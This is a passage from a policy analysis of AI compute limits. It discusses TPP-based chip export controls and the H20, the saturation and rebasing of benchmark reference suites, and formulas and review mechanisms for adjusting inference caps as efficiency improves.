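Unlike a raw FLOP/s cap, a cap measured in TPP avoids disputes over which number format counts. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits, which gives about 15,800 for both.

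All three metrics come from a chip's specifications rather than a test. A benchmark would predict useful performance better, but its result would depend on the program, the compiler and the skill of the person running it. An exporter can calculate TPP before selling any chips, and an official can check the figure against the data sheet. These are probably the main reasons the approach has lasted, and they match the first three rows of the table of properties above.

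The drawback is that chipmakers know exactly what to design for. The US export rules of October 2022 covered chips that had high processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia made the A800 for China, with the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the US government dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area.

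Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the new rules would have covered a chip of its density. It has 15% of the H100's rated arithmetic speed, but more memory and faster access to it. The last three rows of the table apply the simple bounds from the earlier 70-billion-parameter example to both chips.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
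| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Time for one chip to read a 100,000-token prompt | 7 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Most tokens per second from eight chips, 8,000 tokens per conversation | 18,200 | 16,900 |
| Most tokens per second from eight chips, 32,000 tokens per conversation | 4,500 | 5,500 |

The H20 is slow at reading prompts, which depends on arithmetic, but about as fast as the H100 at writing answers, which depends mostly on memory. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in the 8-bit format, an operator could own about 50,000 H100s or 338,000 H20s. In long conversations, the 338,000 H20s together could write about eight times as many tokens as the 50,000 H100s. A capacity index based on long conversations would count one H20 as roughly equal to one H100.

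In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for sales of the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips that matched its memory or connection bandwidth. Three months later Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. As a compromise, a regulator could apply the same idea to an inference limit by calculating a capacity index from published arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, as in the table, instead of running the test. The index would not capture the effect of serving software, but it would be nearly as easy to verify as FLOP/s and much harder to evade with a chip like the H20.

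Export controls are a weaker precedent for monitoring what operators do with their chips. They apply when someone sells or transfers a chip, and Ansari notes that on their own they don't let a government verify how the buyer uses it or detect its resale through a third country. Ansari cites an assessment that they have been "mostly successful" in limiting the spread of the most advanced chips, despite some such resale. None of the three metrics depends on which model a buyer runs, so they offer no precedent for an output limit.

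## How would the limit be revised as models improve?

A limit stated in units of a frozen reference model would still need maintenance, because tasks from the suite get into training data, new systems solve nearly all of them, and companies stop supporting old models. The regulator then has to replace the reference without changing how much work the law permits. A raw FLOP/s cap needs no reference model, but someone has to lower it as models and software improve.

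### How long a task suite lasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months. It is the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps private. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The record later rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but the company's Claude Fable 5 soon reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra then solved the last problem and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6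 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The scores of 88% and 97.6% come from a corrected set of problems, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 it corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed another 7. If all 19 faulty problems had led the grader to reject correct answers, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original set. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI re-scored a selection of older models, and that their scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

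A regulator that found errors in its suite would have to re-score the reference model in the same way. Saved answers can make this easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one problem's grader was found to be faulty in January 2026, and that Epoch AI could re-grade the models' earlier solutions.

Leakage is harder to measure than saturation. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, so there is no sign that access helped. Leakage is a greater concern in cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but models may have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws from the previous three months.

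| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Version from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | 7.1 |

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so leakage doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. Either way, the measured gap between the two models depends heavily on the age of the tasks. A conversion factor based on the old tasks would have made Astra look only slightly more productive than its predecessor.

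Saturation affects an output index less than it affects a score. If two systems both solve every task but one completes ten times as many per hour, the index still shows the difference. But a saturated suite is a problem because it no longer includes the hardest work operators do.

The reference model also becomes harder to run over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models' prices rose, generally because the cheapest hosting services had dropped them. A regulator that wanted to test new tasks on an old reference model might therefore have to host the model itself.

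### Replacing the reference by overlap

Rebasing means replacing the reference model or task suite while keeping old and new figures comparable. The regulator can do this by running the old and new standard installations side by side on the same tasks:

link factor = tasks per hour on the new installation ÷ tasks per hour on the old installation

new limit = old limit ÷ link factor

For example, if the limit is 1,000 units and the new installation completes eight times as many tasks per hour as the old one, the new limit is 125 units, which permits the same amount of work. If the next installation is five times as productive as that one, the limit becomes 25 units.

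Each link introduces an error, and the errors multiply. If every link factor has an independent random error of 10%, the errors partly cancel, so the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of links. If every factor is instead 10% too high, the errors don't cancel, and the limit becomes stricter with each replacement.

| Links since the original reference | Combined random error | Total overstatement if each link is 10% too high | Work permitted in that case, relative to the original limit |
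|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| 2 | 14% | 21% | 83% |
| 4 | 20% | 46% | 68% |
| 8 | 28% | 114% | 47% |

If each suite lasted as long as Tier 4, a regulator would reach eight links in a little over nine years.

The link factor is likely to have errors in both directions. A newer reference model has had more opportunity to train on published tasks, which would make its factor too high. The choice of tasks could make the factor too low. The ratio is undefined for a task the old reference never solves, so the link has to rest on tasks that both models can do. Those tasks are easier, and efficiency seems to improve more slowly on easier tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A link based on easy tasks would then understate progress on hard ones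 and leave the limit too loose for hard work.

The regulator could reduce the accumulated error by keeping the original installation and occasionally comparing the newest reference with it directly. One direct comparison replaces a chain of eight comparisons, but it works only for tasks that the original can still do.

### How SPEC and Epoch AI handle replacement

SPEC, the benchmark organisation, gives each new suite of processor benchmarks its own reference times and offers no formula for converting scores from the old suite. The reference machine for the 2017 suite was a Sun server with chips from 2006. Once SPEC has recorded how long that machine takes on each program, nobody has to run it again, because the programs stay the same until the next suite. A regulator could also record its reference results once, but only if it stopped changing the tasks for each audit. If it started again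 with new units, it would still need a link factor to set how many of them equal the old limit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index keeps one continuous scale by joining benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which fits this equation to all the scores at once:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

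C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. Its capability is then 2 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 point below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 points harder. If a later model scores 50% on the new benchmark, we can estimate that it would score about 95% on the old one without running that test.

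Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on overlap. They also had to fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Otherwise, adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well.

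Links are weakest where scores are close to 0% or 100%. On a 41-problem test with a slope of 1, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises a model's estimated capability by about 0.1, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by about 0.7. Ho and colleagues warn that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates how hard those are. The FrontierMath Erdős test of Adamczewski and Bloom is an extreme case. Only Astra solved any of its problems, although all five models had solved about three-quarters or more of Tier 4. No model has a middling score on both tests, so Epoch AI can't reliably estimate how much harder the newer one is.

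The choice of linking models also affects how hard a test appears. Epoch AI finds that Claude models consistently do better at software engineering than their general index suggests, and worse at mathematics. If only Claude models had taken both a software test and a mathematics test, the mathematics test would look harder than it is for other companies' models.

An index of this kind couldn't serve as the unit of a throughput limit. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 166 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 83. Ho and colleagues also say it leaves out speed and price. The index could help a regulator choose replacement tasks as difficult as the old ones, which would keep the quality standard steady from one suite to the next.

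### Three ways to keep the limit current

A regulator that wants to hold the permitted amount of AI work roughly constant has at least three options. It can state the limit directly in reference units and rebase when the suite wears out. It can set a FLOP/s cap and lower it at scheduled reviews. Or it can write a formula into the law that divides the FLOP/s cap each year by a measured efficiency factor:

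cap after t years = starting cap ÷ (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₜ)

Each g is the factor by which the work per FLOP increased that year. If g is constant, the cap after t years is the starting cap divided by g^t.

| | Limit in reference units | FLOP/s cap with reviews | FLOP/s cap with a yearly formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Each operator's tasks per hour | Chips | Chips |
| What happens between revisions | An operator's permitted FLOP/s falls as its own systems improve | Permitted work grows | Permitted work grows for up to a year |
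| What officials have to decide | When and how to rebase | Each reduction | Which measure of efficiency to use |

The formula combines features of the other two. Inspectors only have to count chips. A few specialists measure efficiency once a year for everyone, using models they can run openly, so no operator has to submit its own models for testing.

Researchers have measured efficiency factors of this kind for years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) called for tracking how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the training compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a 44-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year. An inference cap needs a similar factor for the compute used to run models.

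### What falling prices imply for the formula

Prices are the most convenient evidence on inference. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on Epoch AI's tests by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. They estimated that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

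Putting those figures into the formula gives:

10^20 ÷ 5² = 4×10^18 FLOP/s after two years

10^20 ÷ 10² = 10^18 FLOP/s after two years

By Aguirre's conversion, these caps correspond to about 4,000 and 1,000 H100s, down from 100,000. Both would be too low, because prices also fall for reasons unrelated to work per FLOP. If chips get cheaper or competition forces a company to accept a smaller profit margin, the price of an answer falls, but producing it still takes the same number of operations.

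To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues first looked at open models separately, since anyone can host one and competition should keep margins low. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware prices.

| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME, mathematics | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The results of the two tests differ by a factor of two before the adjustments and are nearly the same afterward. With a factor of 3.2, the cap after two years is about 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the cap implied by the tenfold price decline.

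The hardware adjustment needs a precise definition as well. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. The title of the source they cite refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would make the factor for GPQA Diamond 3.5 and lower the cap after two years by about a sixth.

The statistical uncertainty is much larger. The 90% confidence interval for the factor of 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so the cap after two years could reasonably be anywhere from 4.2×10^19 to 2.2×10^18. The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, not just those that improved on price or score, the adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond was 0.85. By that measure efficiency got slightly worse, so the formula would have raised the cap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest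 that developers may have been aiming for speed or other abilities, but operators running those models would still face a cap based on the most efficient ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the adjusted figure with estimates that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the required score. At 900-fold, the formula would reduce Aguirre's limit to below the speed of a single H100 within two years. The paper attributes the difference between the adjusted figure and the price estimates to hardware, pricing, and developers' use of extra training compute to make models cheaper to run. The last cause does belong in the formula, because it lets an operator do more work with the same inference compute. The paper's estimate of efficiency progress gives half the weight to inference prices and a sixth to each of three other measures.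 A law would have to fix such weights in advance, and operators would have an interest in changing them.

A factor measured at a fixed score also doesn't describe what leading companies do. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. If those costs roughly reflect compute, and the cap fell 3.2-fold a year, an operator that always used the best model would complete at most about a tenth as many tasks each year as the year before, although it would do them better.

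### Published powers to adjust a threshold

Existing proposals mostly rely on officials to revise the limit. Under the plan in *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency could lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, for example because developers could prove that their systems were safe. The agency would agree on limits with the signatory countries, which would then give them legal force. This is the only mechanism here that expressly covers inference as well as training.

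The European Commission already has a similar power over the EU's training threshold. It can update the threshold and add new benchmarks through delegated acts, without full approval by the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above a compute threshold. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, using capability evaluations to help choose the new value. The panel could adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This resembles the measured factor in the formula, though the panel would keep its discretion. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject evaluations as the main trigger because no test covers unknown dangers, but they consider a broad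 suite good enough for calibration. They don't settle which evaluations to use, and they recommend a substantial safety margin until the science improves.

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to slow the efficiency gains themselves. It would restrict research into better algorithms. For training runs between its two thresholds, monitors would probably use a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement, and would flag any run that used a newer one. MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. It also expects efficiency to improve at least threefold a year until the agreement takes effect, perhaps one or two years later. A model trained at the threshold would by then be equivalent to one trained with three to nine times as much compute today.

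A regulator could adapt the whitelist to inference by requiring operators between Aguirre's reporting level and his hard limit to run only models with a known conversion factor. The operators' efficiency could then rise only when the regulator approved a new model. Inspectors would find it as hard as under an output limit to check which models the operators were running.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of that draft, also argues that the fewer parties have to approve a change, the faster the agreement can respond. The agreement's thresholds can change after it takes effect, and an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members would govern it. Other signatories would have to accept thresholds they had no vote on.

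### When one firm makes a discovery

Suppose ten operators each run at the limit and complete one unit of work. Firm A then finds a way to get three times as much work from each FLOP and keeps the method secret. The table shows what each regime permits a year later, before any scheduled review.

| Regime | Firm A | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in reference units | 1 | 1 | 10 |
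| FLOP/s cap with reviews | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Yearly formula, using the most efficient system | 1 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Yearly formula, using the average | 2.5 | 0.83 | 10 |

A limit in reference units affects only Firm A, which has to idle two-thirds of its machines but saves the cost of running them. If the formula uses the most efficient system, Firm A's discovery reduces its rivals' output by two-thirds. Firm A could even demonstrate its efficiency to the regulator to bring about that reduction, without publishing the method. If the formula uses the average, the total stays constant, but work shifts from the other nine firms to Firm A.

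In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a jump of this size, with GPT-6 Astra matching Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. A formula based on the best price would have cut every operator's cap by 60%, even though OpenAI's competitors didn't yet know how to build such a model. The figure also depends on how OpenAI sets its prices, since it charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Sol's prices, Astra would have cost about 16% as much per task as Fable 5.1, and the measured improvement would have been 6.25-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Measuring FLOP per completed task would remove the effect of pricing, but the regulator would need data that companies rarely publish.

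The regulator could base the factor only on open models. Every operator can run those, so the cap would fall only when better methods were available to everyone. But Firm A could then do three units of work until others published an equivalent method.

### Quick revision and legal certainty

An operator spending billions on a data centre needs to know roughly how much of it the law will let it use. Under the formula with a factor of 3.2, an owner of 100,000 H100s that started at the hard limit could run about 31,000 of them after one year and 10,000 after two. The formula is public, but nobody knows its inputs until someone measures them. A reference-unit limit is more predictable in one respect, because the number in the law stays the same and the owner knows more about its own future models than about everyone else's. But the owner could still lose much of its permitted capacity to a rebasing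 error or a change in the task suite.

Scheduled reviews let operators plan until the next review, but they control inference less tightly. If efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year and reviews are held every three years, the permitted work grows about 33-fold between reviews. Annual reviews would limit this growth to 3.2-fold, but each would be an opportunity for lobbying and litigation. Reviewers can consider factors that can't be built into a formula, such as new evidence of danger, and they can stop lowering the cap before the permitted facilities become too small to detect.

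A legislature could get the most certainty by fixing the reductions in advance, for example by dividing the cap by three every year. After five years, the permitted work would be 32 times the intended amount if efficiency had grown sixfold a year, and 1/32 of the intended amount if it had grown only 1.5-fold a year.

Another compromise is to keep the formula but limit each year's reduction and give operators a year's notice. Suppose the law allows at most a fourfold reduction and the measured factor in one year is 10. The cap would fall from 10^20 to 2.5×10^19, and the remaining factor of 2.5 would carry over to the next year. Until then, operators could do 2.5 times the intended amount of work, on top of any gains during the notice period. A regulator that feared a catastrophe from that much extra work would have to set a lower starting cap.
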